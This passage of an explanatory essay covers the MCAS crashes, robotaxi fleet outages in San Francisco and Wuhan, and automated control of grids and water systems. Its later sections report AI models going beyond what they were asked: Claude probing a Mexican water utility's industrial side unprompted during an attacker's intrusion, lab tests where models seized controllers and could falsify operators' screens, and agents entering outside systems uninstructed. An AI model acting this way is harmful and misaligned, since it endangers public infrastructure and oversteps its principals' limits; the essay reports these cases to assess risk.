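Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the crew's actions. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, prompted by the false sensor reading. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces the wording. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments because the Ethiopian report had left them out. It argued that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance, and it later objected to several findings (NTSB, 2023).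 Flightradar24 reported that the French investigators also published comments.

MCAS is still implicated despite the dispute. In 2019 the NTSB itself criticised Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, finding that the company had not tested their responses to all the alerts a failed sensor could produce. None of the crews on the two flights that crashed or the earlier Lion Air flight responded as Boeing had assumed.

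### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months. Every aircraft had the same program, MCAS, so the same kind of sensor failure could trigger it on any of them. Boeing changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the tail further than pilots can counteract by pulling back on the column.

Boeing had already used similar limits in an earlier version of MCAS, which it built for the US Air Force's KC-46A refuelling tanker. The House committee compares the two designs.

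| | KC-46A tanker | MAX before the crashes | MAX after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors used | At least two | One | Two, which must agree |
| Movement | Limited power | Up to 2.5 degrees per activation | Limited so that the column can override it |
| Repeated activation | No | Yes | No, in response to a false reading |
| How pilots can stop or overcome it | Pull back on the column | Cut off power to the trim | Pull back on the column |

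The second sensor reduces the chance of a harmful command. Suppose each sensor gives a false high reading on 1 flight in 100,000. If they fail independently, both do so on only 1 flight in 10 billion. The benefit is smaller if one event, such as icing, can affect both. If the sensors disagree, MCAS can stay off, so there is no need to identify the faulty one.

The other two changes limit the damage if both sensors are wrong in the same way. They cap the total movement, which the old design did not limit, and let a pilot regain control without first diagnosing the fault. A weaker MCAS also helps less when the aircraft really is close to a stall, but that is a reasonable trade for a function that airline pilots should rarely need.

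Limits on movement, like the safety switch on the water tank, protect against a bad command whatever its cause, but only while they stay in place. Boeing describes its changes as software changes, and software limits can be raised, as the increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees shows. A program that could alter its own code might remove such a limit, but it could not close a physical cut-out switch that a pilot had opened.

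### What follows about intelligence

The two crashes show that a program does not need intelligence to play a central part in hundreds of deaths. MCAS could move a surface that the pilots needed to stay in the air, though it could not have planned a route or recognised another aircraft. Besides this control, both accidents required a false reading and a crew that did not stop the program in time.

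It would be a mistake to conclude that intelligence adds little. A more capable program might have recognised that the reading was false. In straight flight and still air, the angle of attack is roughly the angle of the nose above the horizon minus the angle at which the aircraft is climbing. About two and a half minutes after takeoff, the Lion Air aircraft's nose was 3 degrees above the horizon. It was climbing at 1,500 feet a minute, with a ground speed of about 322 knots, or 32,600 feet a minute:

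climb angle = arcsin(1,500 ÷ 32,600) ≈ 2.6 degrees

angle of attack ≈ 3 − 2.6 = 0.4 degrees

This is only an estimate, but 16 seconds earlier the left sensor had shown 18 degrees and the right one −3. The estimate suggests that the left sensor was faulty, whereas comparing the two sensors could not have shown which one was wrong. The calculation needs only school trigonometry, so even a small improvement in reasoning could have made the program much safer without reducing its authority. But a program with so much authority would need its checks to work every time.

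The Lion Air flight the night before the accident gives the best evidence that reasoning mattered. The aircraft, the faulty sensor and the program were the same, but an extra pilot understood what was happening and everyone survived. The comparison is imperfect because a third person also reduces the other two's workload. The extra pilot's diagnosis helped only because Boeing had given the crew a switch that cut off the program's control of the stabilizer.

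## Robotaxi fleets that stopped in San Francisco and Wuhan

The Lion Air crew who cut MCAS off from the tail landed safely. Engineers give robotaxis, or driverless taxis, a similar fallback in which a car stops and waits for help when its software cannot determine what to do. In San Francisco on 20 December 2025 and in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, so many robotaxis stopped at about the same time that the fallback became a hazard.

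Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs the San Francisco service. It had more than 2,500 cars across several US cities at the time of its outage, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). It has since grown to more than 4,000 cars in 15 US cities and about 500,000 paid rides a week, according to GSMinfo's summary of a Fast Company magazine investigation. Apollo Go, the Wuhan service, belongs to the Chinese internet company Baidu. It had more than 1,000 robotaxis, mostly in China, when its outage happened, according to Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*. The service operates in 28 cities worldwide and its cars have travelled more than 240 million kilometres fully driverless, according to Baidu's results for the second quarter of 2026, cited in FintecDaily's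 *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

### The blackout in San Francisco

A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the affected area. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In uncertain cases, a car may first request confirmation from a remote human assistant that it can go, and it waits at the junction for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted these checks out of caution in the early days of its service and that they had worked in smaller outages.

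The confirmation checks also worked for part of this outage. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services in the state, Waymo (2026) reports that some signals were out from noon but its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level. The assistants fell behind, and some of the waiting cars stood still at dark junctions. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the check failed in a small share of cases.

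Waymo has not published how many requests came in or how many assistants were on duty, but a hypothetical example shows how fast such a backlog can grow. Suppose five assistants each answer two requests a minute, so together they answer ten. At eight requests a minute, nobody waits long. At 15 a minute, the queue grows by five every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes for an answer. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) reports that a Waymo attorney, Allison Drutchas, acknowledged at a federal safety forum that the usual extra check was counterproductive in these conditions.

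San Francisco's transport agency collected what the city's own records showed in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed with the CPUC. Fire department dispatch records contain three cases in which a Waymo car got in the way:

- At 2:20 pm, the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it so that other units could get in.
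- At 5:14 pm, dispatchers sent out an ambulance, and a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. Staff called the company's emergency hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- At 5:32 pm, firefighters were sent to a working fire. A Waymo car fully blocked the street in front of one of the later units. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53.

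The first case came well before the surge that Waymo describes, so the overloaded assistants cannot explain every blockage. In the other two, a second queue formed behind the first as dispatchers waited on the hotline. Between about 3 and 8 pm, they called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. That evening, 911 operators were taking about 40% more calls than usual.

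Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked him to take the cars off the road immediately, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day in most areas. The suspension stopped new rides but could not immediately clear the streets, and SFMTA received most of its reports of trouble between 6 and 8 pm.

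The hotline had also failed in June 2025, during an earlier activation of the city's emergency centre. Dispatchers called Waymo five times without getting an effective response, and the company acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

### Checking the figures

Fast Company's later investigation drew on hundreds of pages of public records. Its best-known figures are nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more and about 60 cars removed by hand. Both figures are correct, but they came from Waymo. The company reported in its filing that there were 1,593 such stops between noon and 11 pm in the area without power, and that the car drove on by itself after over 96% of them. That leaves at most 63 stops where someone had to fetch the car. SFMTA rounded this up to 64, and SFCTA, the county transport authority, gives at least 63.

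SFCTA also mistakenly writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Only 829 Waymo cars were in the area at any time during those hours, so the total counts stops, averaging almost two per car.

The figure of 1,593 stops overstates the disruption in some respects. Waymo points out that it includes waits in ordinary congestion, and that its crews collected some cars from places where they were not blocking traffic. The city's count is probably too low, because SFMTA staff prioritized running the city over writing reports. SFMTA found 42 separate incidents that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved a blocked public transport vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. Waymo knew of two cars moved by emergency workers, while the city had records of at least four.

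No one outside Waymo and its regulator can determine how long the streets stayed blocked. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo first treated the stoppage figures as confidential. Waymo released the totals three weeks later but has not given the city the length or location of each stop. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives also declined to say how many remote operators it has for each car.

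### The outage in Wuhan

In Wuhan, the fault appears to have begun within Baidu's Apollo Go service. Its cars started stopping on major roads and elevated expressways at 20:57, according to a police notice reported by TechNode (2026). Police said more than 100 cars had stopped, reported no injuries and gave a "system malfunction" as the preliminary cause. Baidu operated hundreds of robotaxis in the city, so the fault may not have stopped all of them.

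Some passengers got out and walked away, but others were afraid to because they were in the middle lane of a ring road with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger, Lu Guanggu, said that a 20-minute trip had taken nearly two hours, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026). His calls to customer service went unanswered, and about half an hour passed before a recorded message gave a "network issue" as the cause. Another passenger said that the car's emergency button kept disconnecting and that it took more than 20 phone calls to reach anyone, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Videos appeared to show other vehicles hitting stopped robotaxis from behind, so the lack of injuries may be partly luck.

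Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought it more likely that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's central computers than that the driving software had failed. An industry source cited by FintecDaily suggested that an unexpected event had triggered the cars' safety self-check, which made them stop. 凤凰网科技 describes a fault in the cloud system, the remote computers that serve the fleet. These explanations are compatible, since a cloud fault could break the connection and a broken connection could trigger the self-check, but none is an official finding.

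Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish the results of its investigation. By late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). FintecDaily reported in September that Apollo Go had still not explained the cause or said what it had changed.

### Independent stalls and shared faults

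Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and each stalls, on average, once in 1,000 hours of driving. If the stalls are independent, one car stalls per hour on average. The number varies, but not by much:

- In about 37% of hours, no car stalls (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).
- Ten or more stall in the same hour about once in 1,000 years of continuous service.
- The probability that 100 or more stall in a given hour has 160 zeros after the decimal point before the first other digit, so it is practically impossible.

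Now add a fault in something that all the cars share, such as a software update or a central server, and suppose that it stops the whole fleet once in 10,000 hours, or roughly every 14 months. On average it adds only a tenth of a stall per hour:

average stalls per hour = 1,000 ÷ 1,000 + 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1 + 0.1 = 1.1

A company that tracked the average would see its cars become 10% less reliable, which it might reasonably tolerate. But if ten recovery crews can each clear two cars an hour, they can easily handle the independent stalls, yet would need 50 hours to clear 1,000 cars that stalled at once. An event that stalled 100 cars in one evening is strong evidence of a common-cause failure, even if nobody has found the cause.

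Doubling the fleet doubles the number of independent stalls, and the company can hire twice as many crews to handle them. Shared faults do not become more frequent, but each one stops twice as many cars on the same streets. SFMTA makes a similar point when it asks that emergency planning duties grow with fleet size.

Neither real outage was as simple as the example. In San Francisco, the cars shared a cautious rule and a pool of assistants. The blackout triggered the rule in hundreds of cars, which exhausted the pool. The cars did not all stop at once, and most moved on. The blackout also affected resources that might have helped, including mobile phone networks and Waymo's own premises, where power cuts had led the company to start calling cars back at about 3 pm. An analyst who spoke to Wang after the Wuhan outage recommended reviewing the backups in the cars, the central computers and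 the links between them. An intruder who hijacked a fleet's central computers would also be a common cause.

### Fewer crashes than human drivers

The outages are poor evidence of how safely the cars drive from day to day, and the evidence on that is much more favourable. Waymo compares its driverless cars' crashes with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, and Waymo says the human benchmarks cover surface streets. Its latest figures, which cover about 271 million miles (437 million kilometres) in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026, show 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse (55 fewer) and 82% fewer in which an airbag opened (357 fewer).

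If 55 fewer serious crashes is a 95% reduction, human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo's cars had about three. A count of three could easily occur by chance if the expected number for Waymo's cars were one or eight, so the true reduction might be roughly 85% to 99%. That range allows for chance but not for errors in the estimate for human drivers.

Waymo selects the measures and publishes the results, so it matters that others have checked them. Peer reviewers examined an earlier comparison by Waymo researchers (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* lists reductions of 85% in suspected serious injuries and 92% in pedestrian crashes. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the study sorted crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

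Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers. The study compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles in four markets with roughly 222 billion miles driven by people in the same places and years. Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile overall, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. The overall reduction is smaller than those in Waymo's own figures but does not contradict them, because police-reportable crashes include many minor ones. An earlier study of 7.1 million miles by Kusano's group also found a smaller reduction in police-reported crashes (55%) than in crashes with any reported injury (80%).

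*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims covering 25.3 million miles. Autonomous vehicles had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%, when the comparison was limited to recent human-driven cars with modern driver assistance, so better equipment in the cars explains little of the difference.

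Quartz (2026) reports that critics have pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance, and that the worst crashes are rare. Crash counts also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating how Waymo's cars behave around stopped school buses (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes without hitting anything does not raise the crash rate. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts that the benefits of robotaxis may outweigh such burdens, but argues that people have to recognise them first, Futurism reports.

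Waymo's 55 avoided crashes over 271 million miles come to roughly 20 per 100 million miles. If a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and has a city-wide failure once in ten years, that failure would have to cause about 200 crashes' worth of serious injuries to cancel what the fleet had prevented over the decade. As far as the records show, neither outage came close, although SFMTA does not say what happened to the patient who was waiting for the ambulance. Waymo's service has very probably prevented much more serious injury than its outage caused. The same cannot be assumed of Apollo Go, because these crash figures cover only Waymo.

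The balance could be different in a larger emergency. San Francisco officials are thinking of an earthquake like the one in 1906, which started fires that spread through the city. A stalled fleet could block fire engines and evacuation routes when many lives depend on them. Residents who had replaced their cars with robotaxis would also lose their means of evacuating. None of the crash studies measures this risk, and a good record in normal traffic is little evidence of how a fleet would perform in a disaster.

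### When stopping is the hazard

When the software of a single car on a quiet street is uncertain how to proceed, stopping is usually safest. Other drivers can see the car and go around it, while a wrong move at a dark junction could kill someone. Stopping is more dangerous in the fast lane of an elevated road, and the danger grows the longer the car stays there.

It also grows with the number of cars. Suppose an ambulance has to pass 20 junctions, each equally likely to be blocked, independently of the others.

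| Share of junctions blocked | Chance that all 20 are clear |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 82% |
| 1 in 20 | 36% |

The figures are only a guide, because an ambulance driver can take a detour and real blockages cluster, but they show why a rule that works for a few cars can fail for hundreds. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* quotes Koopman as saying after the blackout, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem". He called the episode an operational management failure, and the article presents it as a question of readiness more than of the core software.

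Zhu argues that a car that loses contact should pull over rather than stop in a live lane. This would remove much of the danger if the car can still drive itself and find a space. Finding one would be harder for hundreds of cars searching the same few streets, and there may have been nowhere suitable to pull over on Wuhan's elevated roads.

The alternative is to let the cars act on their own judgement more often, which would block fewer junctions but make each crossing slightly riskier. The right balance depends on how many other cars are already waiting for an answer, and even a much better driver would need to get that information from outside the car. A car that recognised dark junctions with more confidence would make fewer requests, so greater intelligence could still reduce the problem, but it could not do much for cars that stop because a central system has failed.

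### What the companies and regulators changed

Waymo has changed its system to address the overload. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. Staff can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. The company has increased training for its emergency hotline staff and introduced a way to handle the most urgent problems first.

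These fixes are specific to power cuts. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars sat in heavy traffic in San Francisco after a fireworks display until some ran out of charge and blocked the road, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). An alert about dark traffic signals could not have helped, because the cars were stuck in the same traffic jam with limited battery charge. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require a more general safeguard, backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

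San Francisco cannot impose such requirements because the state regulates robotaxis, as Supervisor Bilal Mahmood noted at the March hearing, according to The Voice of San Francisco. SFMTA has asked the state to make companies write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, test them with local agencies and share data on stoppages. Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issues that the current rulemaking needed to address. The 40-minute ambulance delay and the unanswered hotline count against that view, although Waymo's cars handled most dark signals successfully. A legal scholar writing for Stanford CIS also calls for planning that covers lost communications and overwhelmed assistants, and describes local officials as among the best informed and least empowered people in the field.

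California has moved in this direction with AB 1777, a law on how robotaxi companies deal with emergency workers, including electronic boundaries that keep cars away from an emergency. Mahmood contrasted the 53-minute call with the 30-second response that the law was due to require from July 2026, according to The Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site summarising a TechCrunch report. A letter ruling on one of Waymo's applications (CPUC, 2026) records that, after the blackout, CPUC staff also asked the company to explain how it would keep riders safe during operational disruptions, and that it did so in May. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the mayor again turned to the state for help after the July traffic jam.

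China's response was faster and broader. In April, three national agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review the services there. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* cites unnamed sources who said the authorities had also stopped issuing new licences, which kept companies from adding cars or entering new cities. Reuters could not immediately verify that report, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*. The review ended in late June, and cities gradually began to issue licences again. The freeze limited how many cars another shared fault could stop, but only for a few months.

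Apollo Go returned to three outer districts of Wuhan by early August, away from the busiest streets. A smaller service on quieter roads reduces the damage that another outage could do. The cause of the first outage has not been published, so it is harder to judge whether another is less likely, and other companies cannot check their fleets for the same fault.

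## Power grids, water works and data centres under automated control

The San Francisco blackout disrupted much more than robotaxis, because traffic lights and mobile phone networks depended on the same electricity supply. Nearly everything in a city needs electricity and water, so a fault in the equipment that delivers them can affect far more people than a fault in a fleet of cars.

Automatic controls already run much of the equipment in power grids, water works and data centres. An AI system can help run this equipment if the operator gives it access, or it can help an intruder gain access.

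### Screens, controllers and protection devices

The small industrial computer that runs a pump or a circuit breaker is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC). Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software displays readings from controllers at many sites on control room screens and sends the operators' commands back. An operator in charge of a substation 50 kilometres away knows little about it except what the screen shows.

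Protection devices work separately from the control system. A protective relay measures the current in a power line and trips a circuit breaker when it detects an electrical fault, without a command from the control room. If someone orders the breaker closed while the fault is still there, the relay trips it again. Water companies use a simpler device, the relief valve. A spring, whose strength no software command can change, holds the valve shut until the pressure overcomes it.

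Some protection devices are more independent than others. A modern relay is a small computer, and many are networked so that engineers can read them remotely. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes a laboratory test in which an AI model found such a relay, flagged it as critical to safety and worked out a route that might have let the model take control of the relay. Shutdown rules stored in an ordinary controller offer even weaker protection. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure*, a summary by a law firm, cites a CISA advisory about intruders who disabled shutdown and alarm logic in real controllers, creating unsafe conditions without the operators' knowledge.

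Even a relay that nobody can tamper with protects only against the conditions it measures. Opening a healthy breaker causes no overload there, so the relay does not prevent it, even though a hospital may lose power. Protection devices are therefore much better at preventing damage to equipment than at keeping a service running.

### How Google let an AI system run its cooling

Google moved an AI system from advising on data centre cooling to controlling it. In 2016 Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind developed a system that recommended settings for cooling equipment. Managers decided whether to follow each recommendation, and the energy used for cooling fell by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Staff found that carrying out the recommendations took too much work and asked whether the system could make the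 changes itself.

Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the version that did so:

1. Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence and actions that broke limits set by the operators. From the rest, it chose those that should use the least energy.
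4. It sent its choice to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against a second set of limits before acting.

Operators could end AI control at any time. Control then passed gradually to conventional rules to avoid sudden changes. If the AI system broke a safety limit, the controls automatically moved to a neutral state.

Like the limits in the redesigned MCAS, the local check did not depend on why a command was bad. As long as the local system worked and its limits were set correctly, a poor model or an intruder could waste energy but could not push the cooling outside those limits.

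For safety, Google confined the system to a narrow range of settings, which reduced the savings. By the company's own figures, efficiency improved by 12% when direct control began and by about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao expected to widen the limits as the technology matured. As with MCAS, whose limits Boeing widened after the first design, a good record within narrow limits is weak evidence of how the system will perform within wider ones.

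### What AI controls directly and where it only advises

Few operators publish details of machine-learning systems that control equipment directly, and the clearest industrial example comes from a chemical plant. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control equipment, announced in 2022 that an AI system had run part of a distillation process for 35 days, adjusting valves that staff had set by hand. The plant's owner adopted the system for regular use in 2023.

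For grids and water, the best overview is the guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025. It describes some modern controllers that run small, pre-trained models to balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. Most of its other examples from plant operations, such as maintenance forecasts, are advisory. The agencies list established and potential uses together, so the examples do not show how common direct control by AI is. They expect such control to spread because manufacturers are building AI into their devices and some future devices will be able to modify controls.

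Part of the difficulty is that the guidance also applies the word "AI" to fixed rules that engineers write for controllers. In that sense, AI has run factories and waterworks for decades. Learned models have a different problem, which engineers call drift. A model trained on last year's data from a plant can become less accurate when the company replaces a pump or changes a process, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

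The agencies' firmest warning is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. These models can produce plausible but false readings or explanations, and operators may not be able to tell why a model gave a particular answer. The agencies also warn that AI can link actions more tightly, making it easier for a failure to spread. They advise companies to demand that suppliers let them disable AI features and, where possible, run equipment without a constant internet connection.

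An advisory system can also do harm, because false alarms take up the operators' attention. The guidance tells companies to compare a model's false alarms with the number of real faults, and simple arithmetic shows why. Imagine a company with 1,000 pumps, 10 of which will fail this month. A model flags nine of those 10, and it also flags 5% of the 990 healthy pumps:

false alarms = 0.05 × 990 ≈ 50

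share of alarms that are real = 9 ÷ (9 + 50) ≈ 15%

Staff who check 59 flagged pumps a month and find 50 of them healthy may begin to ignore the alarms. Letting the model stop the pumps itself would solve that problem, but it would also shut down 50 healthy pumps a month. Better accuracy would help in either role, but it matters more when nobody checks the model's decisions.

### The attacks on Ukraine's grid

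On 23 December 2015, attackers took control of parts of Ukraine's power grid and opened breakers at dozens of substations belonging to three regional companies. About 225,000 customers lost power. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring supply within about six hours. The attackers had also damaged the equipment that let the control rooms operate substations remotely, so the companies relied on manual work for months.

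On 17 December 2016, a second attack cut off a transmission substation near Kyiv that supplied roughly a fifth of the city's electricity at the time. Engineers again switched to manual control and restored power after about an hour. The commands to the breakers came from a program this time, not from people as in the first attack. Like MCAS, the program followed fixed instructions, and it could do whatever the controls it had reached allowed.

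The second attack may also have been meant to damage equipment. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers had tried to disable protective relays. The attempt failed, but success would have left equipment unprotected while engineers were reconnecting it by hand, and might have caused damage that took far longer to repair. If Slowik is right about the aim, the attackers' mistakes, as well as the engineers' skill, helped keep the outage short.

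The two attacks show that capable people can take physical control of a grid, but the attackers kept it only until somebody reached the breakers. A substation fire in San Francisco that involved no attacker cut off more than half as many customers as the 2015 attack.

### Access is common and destruction is rare

Recent attacks on water companies in the United States required much less skill. On 26 and 27 July 2026, intruders attacked more than 30 municipal systems in Minnesota. In *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota*, Turan (2026) reports that attacks disrupted facilities in at least seven states and caused flooding and loss of pressure. Untreated groundwater can seep into pipes when pressure falls, so some utilities told customers to boil their water. In *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states*, Lyngaas (2026) found no reports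 of contamination and describes the attacks as uncomplicated because the controllers were exposed to the internet.

The attackers reached many more plants than they shut down. *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (Abdullahi, 2026) cites a CISA count of more than 100 exposed systems targeted in July. Mondaq reports that one treatment plant in Minnesota went offline for a few hours. Several utilities kept water flowing by running their equipment manually. US officials suspected Iran but had not formally blamed anyone by the end of July. Nobody has publicly attributed the attacks to AI, and the attackers had little need for it because the controllers were poorly protected.

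To cause serious damage, an attacker has to know what will break the equipment. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) discusses about 40 attacks on industrial organisations that the security company Kaspersky reviewed for the second quarter of 2026. In one of them, an intruder destroyed the compressors of a refrigeration system at an Israeli food producer, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding it. Sending a command to the controller was easier than knowing what would destroy a compressor. By contrast, a program designed to attack Israeli water plants did nothing because of an error in its own code.

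If most attackers are held back by a lack of engineering knowledge, a model's intelligence matters more than the simplicity of the break-ins suggests. A model that understands refrigeration could supply that knowledge to someone who already has access. But the article relies on a small number of cases, and some attacks may have been weak because the attackers wanted only to cause alarm.

### An AI-assisted attempt in Monterrey

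An intrusion at the water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, is a confirmed case of AI-assisted targeting. An unknown attacker compromised several Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the work. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker broke into the utility's office network in January. The attacker then used Claude to explore that network, and Claude identified a system connected to the industrial side and flagged it as an important target.

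WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) notes that the attacker had not specifically asked Claude to look for industrial equipment. Claude tried to log in to the system but failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the equipment that runs the water supply.

The case confirms that AI can help an attacker find industrial controls and plan a way in, but the intrusion had no physical effect. Dragos examined more than 350 files from it, mostly scripts written by AI, and concluded that the techniques were already well known. AI mainly saved time and made up for the attacker's apparent lack of industrial knowledge. Dragos also says it has not observed attackers using AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously. Dragos sells industrial security and might be expected to exaggerate the threat, so its caution is more credible.

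### Tests on simulated and real equipment

Laboratory tests can measure how far models get in an attack, though their targets are easier than most real utilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has an industrial test range, "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on a control system. In April 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the office-network part of the range, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

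A newer version of the same model completed the range in three of ten attempts, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May. No model had done so before. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even a rate of 30% would be useful to an attacker who can try again:

chance of at least one success in five attempts = 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

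This assumes that the attempts are independent and that failures do not alert anyone. That suits the test, because the range has no active defenders and does not penalise the model for setting off alarms. In a real plant, the first failed attempt might lead staff to close the route used by the other four. AISI also starts the model inside the network, so the result does not measure whether it could break in.

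Booz Allen Hamilton, a US contractor that sells cybersecurity services, tested two unnamed AI models from leading companies on real controllers, a motor and a robotic arm in an isolated laboratory. The models achieved all eight goals that Booz Allen set. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) dates the study to 6 October 2026 and describes its findings as preliminary. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting in the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control and moved it.

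A person had to approve any action with a physical effect, so the test measured what a model could do for a cooperative human attacker. It did not establish that a model would do the same on its own initiative. The test also showed that on-site controls can help. In one run, a local setting stopped a model from starting a motor remotely, and a controller at first rejected a stop command. But in many other cases the models got around the obstacle.

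The most worrying result involved a single SCADA gateway. Help Net Security reports that a model could have used it to send commands to 14 devices while changing what the operators saw on their screens. Manual control shortened the Ukrainian companies' outages by hours, but operators have to know that something is wrong before they can send anyone to fix it.

In these tests, better reasoning turned limited access into wider access. That supports the view that intelligence can lead to physical control, at least where defences are weak. The failed login in Monterrey shows that one working defence can be enough to stop an attack, although that attacker used older models than those in the AISI and Booz Allen tests. AI agents also entered outside systems in 2026 without any attacker's instructions, which raises the question of what a model does when nobody has asked it to break in.

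### How a local failure spreads through a grid

Electricity flows through every available path at once, so when one line goes out of service, its load shifts immediately to the others. If they cannot carry the extra load, they fail too, in what engineers call a cascade.

Take a city that draws 240 megawatts (MW) through three identical lines. Each can safely carry 100 MW.

| Lines in service | Load on each line | What happens |
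|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 MW | All three are within their limit |
| 2 | 120 MW | Both are overloaded, and one soon disconnects |
| 1 | 240 MW | The last line disconnects |
| 0 | – | The whole city is without power |

Someone who opens one breaker can therefore black out the city even though two undamaged lines remain. Every relay has worked as intended, because each one kept its line from overheating. If the operators had cut 40 MW of demand after the first line was disconnected, the other two could have carried the remaining 200 MW, and most of the city would have kept power.

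Grid companies reduce this danger by leaving spare capacity. For *n* identical lines, each able to carry *C*, the largest load that can survive the loss of any one line is:

maximum load = (n − 1) × C

Three 100 MW lines should therefore carry no more than 200 MW between them. To survive the loss of two lines, they could carry only 100 MW, which is safer but leaves two-thirds of the capacity unused. Companies commonly plan for the loss of one major component because independent failures rarely coincide. If each line fails on one day in 1,000, two of the three fail on the same day about three times in a million days, or once in 900 years.

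An intruder or a shared software fault can open two breakers in the same second, and then the 900-year estimate no longer applies. Three lines provide less protection if the same compromised controller operates all of them.

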